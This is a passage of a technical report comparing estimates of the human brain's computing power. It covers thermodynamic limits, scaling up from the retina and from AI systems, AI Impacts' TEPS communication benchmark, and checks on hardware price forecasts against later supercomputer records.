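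Sandberg compared the ceiling with the computation needed to simulate the brain. The corrected ceiling allows about 8 million erased bits per synapse per second, assuming 10^11 neurons with 8,000 synapses each. Simulating each synapse with the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. A computer at body temperature that erased more than seven bits per FLOP would therefore need more energy than the brain uses, even if it were as efficient as physics allows. Sandberg noted that Izhikevich's model needs about a hundredth of the arithmetic, so the energy limit may be a reason to use a simpler model.

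### The dispute over Cannell's argument

Cannell, who had estimated that running a brain model on a graphics card would take about 10^17 FLOP/s, also argued that the brain is close to the physical limits on energy efficiency. This seems wrong at first, because if the brain uses 20 watts and 10^14 spikes pass through its synapses each second, each one uses about 70 million times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

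Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, attributes much of the gap to the energy needed to move information. Brains and chips are both mostly wiring by volume, and both lose energy as signals travel. He divides a wire into the smallest pieces that could carry a bit and counts at least one minimal unit of energy for each piece. A signal that travels a long way relative to the size of those pieces therefore uses far more energy than erasing one bit.

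He also thinks the textbook minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts per bit at room temperature, is too low for a working machine. He argues that erasing a bit quickly and reliably takes closer to 1 electronvolt. At that level, 20 watts would be enough to erase only about 10^20 bits per second.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects his thermodynamic argument. Critics mainly object that moving a bit from one place to another requires no minimum energy in principle. Even if every known wire wastes energy, better engineering could change that. On this view, the brain may be near the limit for a machine built the way it is, but it is far from Landauer's limit.

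Cannell and his critics could both be right, because his argument concerns machines that send signals through ordinary wires or axons, while they are asking what physics would allow in any machine. His limit is more useful for judging whether engineers could soon build a computer that does the brain's work on much less power. The dispute matters less for estimating FLOP/s. Even a brain that wastes no energy could spend most of it on moving signals, so we couldn't infer from its power consumption how much arithmetic a computer needs to do the same tasks.

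## Estimates from replacing one part of the brain and scaling up

Computer programs already do some of the jobs that particular parts of the brain do, and it is fairly easy to count their operations. Anyone who knows how many operations such a program needs, and how much of the brain does the same job, can scale up to the whole:

whole-brain FLOP/s = program's FLOP/s × (size of the brain ÷ size of the part)

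Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It avoids having to decide how many FLOPs to count for each spike, but it depends on three assumptions. The program must do what that part of the brain does. The rest of the brain must do about as much computing per unit as that part. And the unit used to compare their sizes, which could be mass, neurons or energy use, must be a good guide to the amount of computing.

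### The retina

The best-known example uses the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends its output to the rest of the brain along the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Each fibre comes from a ganglion cell, which responds to one small patch of the image. The cell signals differences in brightness between neighbouring points, which may indicate an edge, or changes over time, which may indicate movement.

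Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared these cells with robot vision programs, which took about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. He thought the retina processed about ten images per second. The calculation has two steps:

1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

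The factor of 100,000 comes from the size of the brain, about 1,500 cubic centimetres, relative to the retina. According to Carlsmith, Moravec compared masses in 2008. If the retina weighs 0.02 grams, the brain is about 75,000 times heavier, which gives 7.5 × 10^13 instructions per second, or 10^14 after rounding. Counting one instruction as one FLOP, the rounded figure is a tenth of Carlsmith's median. Moravec used his estimate to predict that affordable machines would be powerful enough to match the brain in the 2020s.

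The estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. Moravec admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that do the combined work of about a thousand neurons without modelling each one. The method's main attraction is that it can account for such shortcuts, which a count of signals at synapses can't do.

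Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. A third or a three-hundredth might seem just as plausible, and would imply an estimate for the brain of 10^13 or 10^15 instructions per second.

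### What the robot programs left out

The retina does more than detect edges and movement. It can anticipate the path of a moving object, respond when an expected flash doesn't come, adjust to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and suppress vision while the eyes jump between points. Ten images per second may also be too few, since people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected the figures for robot vision to be accurate, so the main doubt is about the retina's other functions.

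More recently, researchers have tried to capture that work with programs that predict the signals of real ganglion cells. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues published a three-layer neural network that predicts how a salamander's cells respond to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recordings, not far below the retina's reliability of 0.8. The network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOPs to predict one second of one cell's output.

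Most of that computing is in the early layers, which many cells can share, so the FLOP/s per cell depends on how many cells the network predicts at once. If it predicts 2,500, modeling each one takes about 10^7 FLOP/s, and modeling a retina with a million ganglion cells takes 10^13. If it predicts only the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, modeling each one takes about 2 × 10^9, and modeling the retina takes 2 × 10^15. Carlsmith used the lower figure but wasn't sure how to choose the number of cells.

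He made a similar calculation for a 2017 network by Batty and colleagues, which predicts the responses of primate retinal cells. It needs about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell if each cell has its own copy of the network, or 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina. The estimates from the two networks are 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's starting figure of 10^9. Both networks are still incomplete models of the retina, because they work on small black-and-white images and don't adapt to changes in light.

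Carlsmith suspects that both networks are much larger than necessary, because their FLOP/s depend on design choices that nobody has shown to be essential. He would also be surprised if the retina's other functions took 10,000 times as much computing as detecting edges and movement. He notes that an image classifier can run on about 10^10 FLOP/s. It takes in larger colour images than these networks do and identifies the objects in them, so it probably does some of the retina's work and much that the retina doesn't do.

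Part of the gap may come from a difference in goals, because a network that predicts a cell's spikes is closer to an emulation, while a robot only needs to find edges.

### The choice of unit

Moravec gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. If he had scaled by neurons instead of size, he would have multiplied by only 1,000 and got 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of his published estimate. Carlsmith compares several units:

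| Unit | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, starting from 10^9 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |

The range for mass is wide because authors disagree about how much the retina weighs. Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams, 20 times Moravec's figure.

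Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and closely packed. He argued that evolution can shrink neurons without changing the total energy and materials they need. Sandberg preferred to scale by the number of neurons, because brain tissue and retinal tissue have different structures and constraints. Anyone who thinks computing mostly happens at synapses has a reason to scale by synapses instead, which gives the highest figures in the table.

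The retina may not be typical of the brain. It probably changes less with experience, has fewer connections and less feedback, and does one specialised set of jobs, so other tissue might do more computing per gram or per neuron. But Moravec argued that vision is so important that evolution may have made the retina do an unusual amount of computing for its size. Meister told Carlsmith that the retina, which probably has about a hundred types of cell, is not particularly simple.

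Applying the same ratios to the two neural networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. With Moravec's starting figure included, estimates from the retina range from 10^12 to 10^20. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as only weak evidence that his own range is too low.

### Image recognition and the visual cortex

Carlsmith also tried the method on the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see. For the program, he chose EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses include the right category about 95% of the time, roughly matching human performance. It uses 10^9 FLOPs per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second, which is about as fast as people can recognise images.

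There is some evidence that such networks and the visual cortex work in similar ways. Both contain units that detect edges and curves. In one study, a network trained to classify images accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the spiking of neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex, or V1, which handles early stages of vision.

To scale up, Carlsmith needed to know how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes to this kind of classification, and how much more computing the network would need to do it as well as a person. He made up three combinations:

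| Estimate | Share of visual cortex | Share of the brain, by neurons | Increase in the network's FLOP/s | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle case, the network needs 10^12 FLOP/s to reach human performance. If the network does the same work as 0.1% of the brain, matching the whole brain would take 10^15 FLOP/s.

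Carlsmith gives these results even less weight than his estimates from synapses. The visual cortex does much more than label pictures. In mice, activity in V1 also reflects the animal's movements and where it thinks it is in a virtual maze. People can recognise both a particular mug and mugs in general, and they cope better than image-recognition networks with unfamiliar kinds of photographs. On one set of such photographs, the networks' performance fell by 40% to 45%.

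The increases in the table are guesses too. The tenfold increase roughly accounts for the human eye's higher resolution, and the hundredfold increase is based on a larger network that performs better on new photographs. Carlsmith said he had pulled the thousandfold increase out of thin air. Choosing a different program would also change the estimate, since a network that locates several objects in a picture can use 300 times as many FLOPs per image as EfficientNet-B2.

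His biggest worry is that the share of the visual cortex may not be a meaningful number. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that there is an answer, even though someone might feel sure that it is at least a millionth.

He still considers the comparison weak evidence that his range isn't much too low. To get an estimate well above 10^17 FLOP/s, someone would have to claim that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the computing needed to do the work of 1% of V1.

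### Speech, translation and the case for 10^15

Drexler made similar comparisons in his 2019 report and got lower answers:

| Task | AI system | System's FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising ten images per second | Google's Inception | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 |
| Transcribing speech | Baidu's Deep Speech 2 | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Translating one sentence per second | Google's neural translation system | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |

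He concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity.

His argument doesn't require the shares to be accurate. For the brain to need more than 10^15 FLOP/s, the image system would have to do the work of less than 0.001% of the brain, the speech system less than 0.0001%, and the translation system less than 0.01%. Drexler thought it implausible that such substantial tasks would all use so little of the brain.

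Drexler and Carlsmith both start from 10^10 FLOP/s for an image-recognition program. Carlsmith raises this figure to what a program might need to match a person. Drexler keeps the figure and estimates what share of the brain's activity would be needed to do only what the program does. For translation, that includes handling vocabulary, grammar and idiom but not any broader understanding of the text. Drexler's method avoids guessing how much computing power a better program would need, but the share is hypothetical because no part of the brain does only what the program does.

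The three comparisons are also not fully independent. In each one, Drexler had to judge the share of the brain himself, and he could only use tasks that AI systems of the time did well. These tasks may need the least computing relative to the brain tissue people use for them. If so, adding more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias.

An older comparison gives a somewhat higher figure. Kurzweil started with a program by Lloyd Watts that locates sounds using about 10^11 calculations per second. He assumed that this task takes 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith lists this estimate and two of Drexler's but did not check them.

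### Language models

In 2023 Drexler wrote that language models had strengthened his conclusion because they extended the comparison to more obviously cognitive tasks. The method also works for a language model, though the calculation below is simple arithmetic, not a published estimate.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model uses about two FLOPs per active parameter, one to multiply and one to add. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token.) Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters and writes 10 tokens per second. It then needs:

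2 × 50 billion × 10 = 10^12 FLOP/s

In *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) estimates that people talk at 100 to 300 words per minute. Assuming two tokens per word, this is about 3 to 10 tokens per second.

Matching the whole brain would take 10^14 FLOP/s if the model does the work of 1% of the brain, or 10^15 if it does the work of 0.1%. An estimate much higher than 10^15 therefore implies either that writing fluent text on almost any subject is much less than a thousandth of what the brain does, or that the model's writing is a poor substitute for a person's.

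Estimating the brain's computing power from a language model requires the same two premises as Moravec's estimate from the retina. The model must do the same job as some part of the brain, and the rest of the brain must do a similar amount of computing for its size. A language model does far more of what people call thinking than an edge detector does. But the share of the brain it matches is a guess, because nobody can isolate and weigh the tissue used to write an essay, as Moravec could with the retina.

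The 10^12 FLOP/s estimate also leaves out the long chain of reasoning that many models write before they answer. A model that writes 99 tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer would need 10^14 FLOP/s to deliver the answer at the same speed. The estimate doesn't cover movement or much perception either. Olin-Ammentorp gives the example of a driver who notices an unusual rumbling from one wheel. A language model may be able to explain the noise, but the driver has already picked it out from the traffic, the weather and the car's normal sounds.

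The calculation also leaves out learning on the job. It assumes that the model's parameters stay fixed, whereas a person can use new knowledge within seconds of learning it. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a leading language model in 2025 took about 10^25 operations, and that further training to adapt it takes 0.1% to 1% of that. At 10^12 FLOP/s, even the smaller amount would take more than 300 years.

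### Energy per token

Olin-Ammentorp also compares the energy that people and language models use per token, because a modern AI chip uses hundreds of watts and a brain only tens, but the chip may produce text much faster. If a brain uses 20 watts, his figures for the speed of conversation imply 2 to 6 joules per token. He found that language models running on an NVIDIA A10, an older graphics processor, could use about the same amount or less.

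The comparison favours the machines in two ways. It treats all the brain's energy as being used for talking, though a person in conversation is also seeing, hearing and keeping their balance. It also includes any language model that scored at least as well as one he calls "ChatGPT-2", presumably OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, so some of the models may write far worse than a person speaks.

Olin-Ammentorp recognised that language may not be a good measure of thought, so he also estimated the energy used at synapses. Assuming the brain uses 20 watts and has an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second, he calculated that it performs about 20 trillion synaptic operations per joule. He gives the number of synapses as 500 billion, but his result requires about 500 trillion. Most AI chips perform fewer operations per joule, though chips that use less precise numbers have narrowed the gap.

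Neither comparison gives the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because the number of operations a computer can do per joule depends on its chip. But the corrected synapse count allows a rough comparison with the language model. At 0.7 spikes per second, 500 trillion synapses receive about 3.5 × 10^14 signals per second. If each signal is worth one FLOP, the model's 10^12 FLOP/s is about 0.3% of the brain's total. The two approaches then agree only if the model does the work of about 0.3% of the brain, and nobody has measured that share.

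## AI Impacts' estimate from communication between neurons

The number of signals that reach the brain's synapses each second is also a measure of communication, and using it that way avoids deciding how many FLOPs to count for each signal. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, first published in May 2015, compares this number with how fast supercomputers can move information internally. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, announced that by this measure the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer of the time.

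### Reasons for measuring communication

Moving information within a computer gets harder as the computer grows, because doubling the number of processors more than doubles the connections needed for fast communication between them. In very large computers, communication often limits speed more than arithmetic does.

AI Impacts suspected that the same is true of the brain. Axons seem to make up much of its mass, and AI Impacts used Lennie's energy budget to estimate that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes to communication. Evolution would probably have put those resources to other uses if extra communication weren't worth much. This is some evidence, but a brain limited by something else would still need a lot of axons. AI Impacts also acknowledged that a computer designed differently from the brain might have a different bottleneck.

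Communication is also easier to count than computation. Researchers can estimate the number of spikes, which carry nearly all of the brain's long-distance messages, but nobody knows exactly what to count as one of the brain's operations. Forecasts based on ordinary computers are also unreliable because engineers can build custom chips that do one kind of arithmetic much faster. AI Impacts expected custom hardware to improve communication less, though it had not investigated this.

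AI Impacts wanted a relatively independent check on the estimates by Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom, but its method is only partly independent. Like most of the older estimates, it starts from the number of synapses and the firing rate, so a mistake in either would affect both its estimate and theirs. Its comparison with computers is new and uses their scores on a benchmark.

### The TEPS benchmark

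TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. A graph here is a set of nodes joined by links, called edges. In a social network, each person is a node and each friendship is an edge. The benchmark program creates a very large random graph and picks 64 nodes as starting points. From each one, it runs a breadth-first search, which visits all the nodes one link away, then all those two links away, and so on. A computer's score is the number of edges it follows per second.

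The search involves very little arithmetic, and the next node could be stored anywhere in the machine, so the score depends mainly on how fast the computer can fetch data from memory and send messages between processors. The Graph500 list has ranked computers by their scores since 2010.

A brain can't run the benchmark, so AI Impacts treated neurons as nodes, synapses as edges, and each spike through a synapse as one traversal:

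TEPS = synapses × average firing rate

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) × (0.1 to 2 per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

That is between 18 trillion and 640 trillion. The highest-scoring computer in November 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, scored about 24 trillion, which is within the brain's estimated range, near the bottom.

AI Impacts suggests reading the result as the minimum communication a computer would need to simulate every connection and spike. This minimum does not apply to a machine that only has to do the brain's tasks.

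### How well a brain fits the benchmark

The comparison assumes that most important communication is between neurons, so it leaves out signals inside them. AI Impacts accepted that this could make the estimate too low. Christiano gave a reason to think that the estimate omits no important communication between cells. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he expected glia, diffusing chemicals and electric fields to carry less information than axons, because axons would probably not use so much of the brain's resources if there were a better way to send messages. His argument doesn't cover dendrites. He pointed out that communication is hard to distinguish from computation at very short distances, so anyone who thinks dendrites do a lot of computing should expect the TEPS figure to leave it out.

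AI Impacts also assumes that following an edge does about the same job as sending a spike. Spikes can carry information in their timing. Christiano estimated that a neuron that fires about once a second, with timing precise to a millisecond, sends about 10 bits per spike, since it could have fired at any of about 1,000 moments and 2^10 is about 1,000. Precision to a microsecond would only double this to 20 bits. One of the people behind the AI Impacts estimate expected sending a spike and following an edge to differ by less than about a factor of two, but had not looked into it. What happens to the information when it arrives may matter more than the amount. A neuron has to combine the effects of all the signals it receives, which the benchmark doesn't test because a search only has to reach each node once.

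According to a summary by AI Impacts, roughly 80% of the brain's 850,000 kilometres of axons and dendrites consists of local connections, which average 0.68 millimetres in length. A program could therefore store neighbouring neurons close together and send fewer messages across the machine. The benchmark's random graphs don't allow this, so a computer might follow a brain's connections faster than it follows those in the benchmark.

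The size of the graph is a bigger problem. In 2015 the largest graphs in the benchmark had about 2 trillion nodes, around twenty times as many as the brain has neurons, but only 32 links per node on average. AI Impacts puts the average neuron at 3,600 to 6,400 links, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. It argued that this difference matters little, because ten connected nodes with ten links each are much like one node with about ninety. It thought the number of links and how often the computer follows them matter most, and it expected the work per link to grow only with the logarithm of the number of links.

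That may be right about speed, but a computer also has to store the graph. Graph500's June 2025 list includes a single-server machine at Hunan University that reached 1.8 trillion TEPS, almost as much as the supercomputer Tianhe-2 reached with 8,192 servers. The Hunan machine's graph had only 67 million nodes and about a billion edges. Ten of these machines would match the bottom of the brain's range in TEPS, but there is no reason to think they could hold a graph with 180 trillion edges. A TEPS score is therefore useful for comparing a computer with the brain only if the computer achieved it on a graph of similar size to the brain's.

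### From TEPS to FLOP/s

To compare its result with other estimates, AI Impacts converted it to FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* compares the scores of the top eight computers on the Graph500 list with their arithmetic speeds. Some of them had used only part of the machine for the benchmark, so AI Impacts reduced their arithmetic speeds in proportion. They managed between about 1 and 2 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, with a median of 1.9 billion. If brains have the same ratio, then:

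0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS ÷ 0.0019 TEPS per FLOP/s ≈ 0.9 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The bottom of this range is about nine times Carlsmith's median of 10^15, and the top is a few times higher than the top of his range. The difference comes from the conversion, which amounts to allowing about 530 FLOPs for each spike through a synapse. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100, based on what synapses do. The 530 figure reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in a few supercomputers, and AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether brains have a similar balance.

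Even among computers, the ratio is less reliable than the close agreement between the eight machines suggests. IBM's Blue Gene/Q machines dominated the top of the list at the time, so several of the eight probably shared a design. The supercomputer Fugaku performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and scored 204 trillion TEPS on the June 2025 list, which is about 2,000 FLOPs per edge. Using its ratio would raise the estimate for the brain to between 3.5 × 10^16 and 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

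The FLOPs in these ratios may also be more precise than a model of the brain needs. The arithmetic speeds come from the Top500 list, which measures calculations on 64-bit (double-precision) numbers, while Carlsmith thought a model of the brain would need only 8 bits.

### Christiano's comparison with a single chip

Christiano agreed that communication may be easier to estimate than computation, but his figure was much lower. He reasoned that if two computers are about equal in one respect and you can't measure any others, your best guess should be that they are about equal in those too. Brains and computers both have limited energy and space to divide between communication and computation. Because each is more useful with plenty of the other, he thought a roughly even split would work well in a wide range of cases.

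Christiano estimated that the brain's long-distance connections carry about 10^9 bytes per second. He estimated that its short-distance connections, which let each neuron reach about 10 million nearby neurons, carry about 10^11. A V100 chip can exchange 10^12 bytes per second with its own memory, about ten times the brain's short-distance capacity, and 3 × 10^11 with the rest of a computer, about 300 times the brain's long-distance capacity. Christiano said that, if we knew nothing else, this might suggest that the brain's computing power is at most comparable to the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

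He recognised that the ratio of computation to communication varies between kinds of computer. Traditional processors do less arithmetic than graphics chips for each byte they move, so using the ratios of traditional processors would give very low estimates for the brain.

Much of the gap between 10^14 and AI Impacts' 10^16 or more comes from how the two methods count a spike. Christiano counts a spike as one message of about 10 bits, however many synapses it reaches. AI Impacts counts a separate traversal at every synapse, so one spike might count thousands of times. Cannell's point about the slow memory of graphics cards supports the higher count. If the V100 has to fetch a weight for every signal at a synapse, its tenfold advantage becomes a hundredfold shortfall. Christiano allowed for larger amounts of very short-distance communication but left them out of the comparison.

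Carlsmith reported both results, 10^14 FLOP/s from the V100 and 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s from TEPS. He described them as extremely preliminary and thought the method had several problems. Christiano's argument is meant for someone with no other evidence about the brain's computing power. Evidence from synapses and AI systems, though weak, reduces the need for that argument.

### The price forecast

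AI Impacts also used TEPS to predict when hardware equal to the brain would cost no more than $100 an hour, its figure for a well-paid person. It spread Sequoia's price of about $250 million over five years, which comes to $5,704 an hour, and added about $395 an hour for electricity. Dividing the total by Sequoia's score gives $0.26 an hour for each billion TEPS. Matching the brain would therefore have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour in 2015.

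The price per billion TEPS ranged from $0.09 to $4.75 among the five supercomputers AI Impacts examined, but most of that spread disappeared when it allowed for machines that had run the benchmark on only some of their processors. It chose Sequoia because the laboratory that bought it had given the price. Sequoia's price per billion TEPS was $0.26, the same as that of an iPad 3 someone had also entered in the benchmark.

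AI Impacts assumed that the TEPS a dollar buys would increase tenfold every four years. It took this rate from the long-term trend in FLOP/s because the TEPS benchmark's short history was a poor guide. The best score had grown more than a thousandfold in the first two years, partly because people were testing existing machines for the first time, and had then stopped growing for a while. Grace called the resulting rate a "fairly wild guess". At that rate, the price of hardware equal to the brain would fall below $100 an hour in seven years (2022) if the brain is at the bottom of AI Impacts' estimated range, and in about thirteen or fourteen (by 2029) if it is at the top. Grace noted that this was later than implied by Moravec's figures, which put the price below $100 an hour already, or by Kurzweil's, which put it there in about four years.

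A record from November 2025 makes it possible to check this. According to Goel's *How NVIDIA H100 GPUs on CoreWeave’s AI Cloud Platform Delivered a Record-Breaking Graph500 Run*, the chipmaker NVIDIA reached 410 trillion TEPS with 8,192 of its H100 chips in a Dallas data centre. A machine that fast could go through every friendship on Earth in about three milliseconds if everyone had 150 friends. The score is about two-thirds of the way up the brain's estimated range. The Dallas cluster still ranked first in June 2026, ahead of China's LineShine and Japan's Fugaku, according to *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026) from MEXT, Japan's science ministry.

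Each H100 contributed about 50 billion TEPS, so the brain's range corresponds to 360 to 12,800 chips. Goel doesn't give a rental price, so the table shows the cost at three assumed prices.

| Assumed price per chip per hour | Bottom of the brain's range, per hour | Top of the brain's range, per hour | Fall in price per TEPS since May 2015 | Years for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $360 | $12,800 | 13 times | 9.4 |
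| $2 | $720 | $25,600 | 6.5 times | 12.9 |
| $4 | $1,440 | $51,100 | 3.3 times | 20.5 |

If the price of TEPS had fallen tenfold every four years, it would have been about 420 times lower by November 2025, and matching the brain's estimated range would have cost between $11 and $400 an hour. To keep up with that trend, an H100 would have to cost about three cents an hour. At the electricity price AI Impacts used, five cents per kilowatt-hour, that would roughly cover the chip's electricity, with nothing left to pay for the chip itself. The assumed rate was therefore much too fast, at least for this machine.

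The first part of the forecast, that the bottom of the range would cost $100 an hour by about 2022, has very probably failed too. For 360 H100s to cost $100 an hour, each could cost no more than 28 cents an hour. Over five years that is about $12,000, which would have to cover the chip, its share of the servers and network, and its electricity. The older V100 alone cost about $10,000. The date for the top of the range is still a few years away, but H100s would have to cost less than one cent an hour each to meet that part of the forecast.

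The low figures look even more optimistic when memory is considered. The Graph500 list of June 2025 shows 2,688 gigabytes of memory for each server in the Dallas cluster, and each server has eight chips. The 45 servers that hold 360 chips would have about 121 terabytes, or less than one byte for each of 180 trillion synapses. Recording which neuron a synapse leads to takes up to five bytes. Storing five bytes per synapse would require the memory of about 2,700 chips, more than seven times the 360 based on the TEPS score. The record run used a graph with 35 trillion edges, between a ninth and a fifth of the number of synapses in the brain.

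Other differences would make the true price lower than those in the table. AI Impacts counted only hardware and electricity, while a rental price also covers staff, buildings and profit. The Dallas cluster dates from 2023, and newer chips may follow edges more cheaply. Software also affects the price. Half as many servers in the same cluster scored 127 trillion on the June 2025 list, so NVIDIA got about 1.6 times as much from each server five months later. None of these differences seems large enough to close the gap of 30 to 130 times between the table's prices and the assumed trend.

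### AI Impacts' other hardware estimates

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) notes that the price of computing was by then falling more slowly, by a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years. If the price of TEPS had fallen at that rate since 2015, the bottom of the brain's range would cost $100 an hour between about 2032 and 2042, and the top would not reach that price before the late 2040s.

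On the same page, AI Impacts estimates a 30% chance that "human-level hardware" already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later. Such hardware does as many computations per second as a brain and costs no more than a person. At $100 an hour for three years, a buyer could spend $2.6 million on the machine. AI Impacts takes the brain's computing power to be 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so the hardware would have to provide 4 to 130 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 provided 0.3 to 30 × 10^9. Depending on which ends of these ranges are used and how fast prices fall, the date of parity ranges from 14 years before 2017 to 41 years after it. AI Impacts then repeated the calculation with probability distributions, added a much wider set of brain estimates, and gave the narrower set 60% of the weight. It said that it was not confident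 in the results.

AI Impacts converted the FLOP/s range in that calculation from TEPS, so the probabilities depend on the untested ratio between arithmetic and communication. The reason for measuring communication was that arithmetic might not be the bottleneck, and converting to FLOP/s and then looking for the cheapest arithmetic ignores that possibility. Using 2015 prices, AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* puts hardware that matches the brain in TEPS at $200 million to $7 billion. At its price for arithmetic, $3 × 10^-9 per FLOP/s, hardware that matches the converted range would cost only about $27 million to $1 billion, or about a seventh as much.

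That page also prices brain-level hardware directly from estimates of the brain's computing power in FLOP/s. The estimates run from 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOP/s, which gives prices from $100,000 to $3 × 10^16. AI Impacts thinks the brain probably holds 10 to 100 terabytes, which would have cost $300 to $3,000 on the slower memory that computers use for long-term storage. The prices for TEPS, FLOP/s and storage can't simply be added together, because a machine bought for its TEPS also does arithmetic.

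AI Impacts has not kept these figures or its 2015 literature review current. It last updated its TEPS page in December 2020. It warns on another of its hardware pages that the contents of that page are out of date and may have been wrong even in 2015.

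## Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of the brain's computing power vary far more than AI Impacts' own figures do. The ones AI Impacts collected range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, a difference of 16 orders of magnitude. AI Impacts included only the three levels of emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop participants favoured. This leaves out the estimate of 10^43 FLOP/s for following every molecule, which would have widened the range.

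The authors asked different questions, modelled the brain at different levels of detail, started from different biological figures, counted in different units and sometimes made mistakes. These causes overlap, since someone who wants an emulation usually also chooses a more detailed model, so their effects don't add up neatly to 16. Much of the variation below roughly 10^17 comes from biological figures and units, while most of the variation above it comes from modelling smaller parts of the brain.

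### The question and the level of detail

Kurzweil's 2005 book gave estimates for two goals. Grace (2015) quotes him as believing that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough for "functional emulation of human intelligence", by which he meant doing what a person's intelligence does. According to Carlsmith, he also gave an upper limit of 10^19 for the more demanding goal of a simulation that reproduces someone's personality. The entire thousandfold difference comes from the extra calculations he allowed for dendrites.

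Estimates for emulating the brain can be three to ten orders of magnitude higher than estimates for matching its performance. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, while the workshop participants favoured levels of emulation that need 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

Even among simulations, the level of detail can matter more than any other factor. In 2012 the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop reported the neuroscientist Markram's estimate that a very detailed simulation of the brain would need about 10^18 FLOP/s. Markram's 2018 figure for a simulation of the brain's molecules, 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, is 400 billion times higher. A difference in expertise can't explain the gap, because both figures are his.

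### Freitas and Bostrom

Two estimates from the 1990s differed widely even though they used the same method. Freitas (1996) and Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) both multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and the number of signals each synapse receives per second, then converted the signals into operations.

| Input | Freitas | Bostrom | Ratio |
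|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^10 | 10^11 | 10 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Bits per signal | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Bits per operation | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| Operations per second | 1.6 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 160,000 |

Freitas rounded his result to 10^12 and Bostrom his to 10^17. Before rounding, the results differ by a little over five orders of magnitude. The first three rows, which concern biology, account for a factor of 500, and the next two, which concern what to count as an operation, account for a factor of 320.

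Better data would remove most of the difference between the biological figures. Freitas assumed only 10^13 synapses, at least ten times too few, but his firing rate was probably about ten times too high. These mistakes roughly cancel, so his 10^14 signals per second is in the middle of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15. Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 synapses is reasonable, but his firing rate is too high, so his total of 5 × 10^16 signals per second is 50 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

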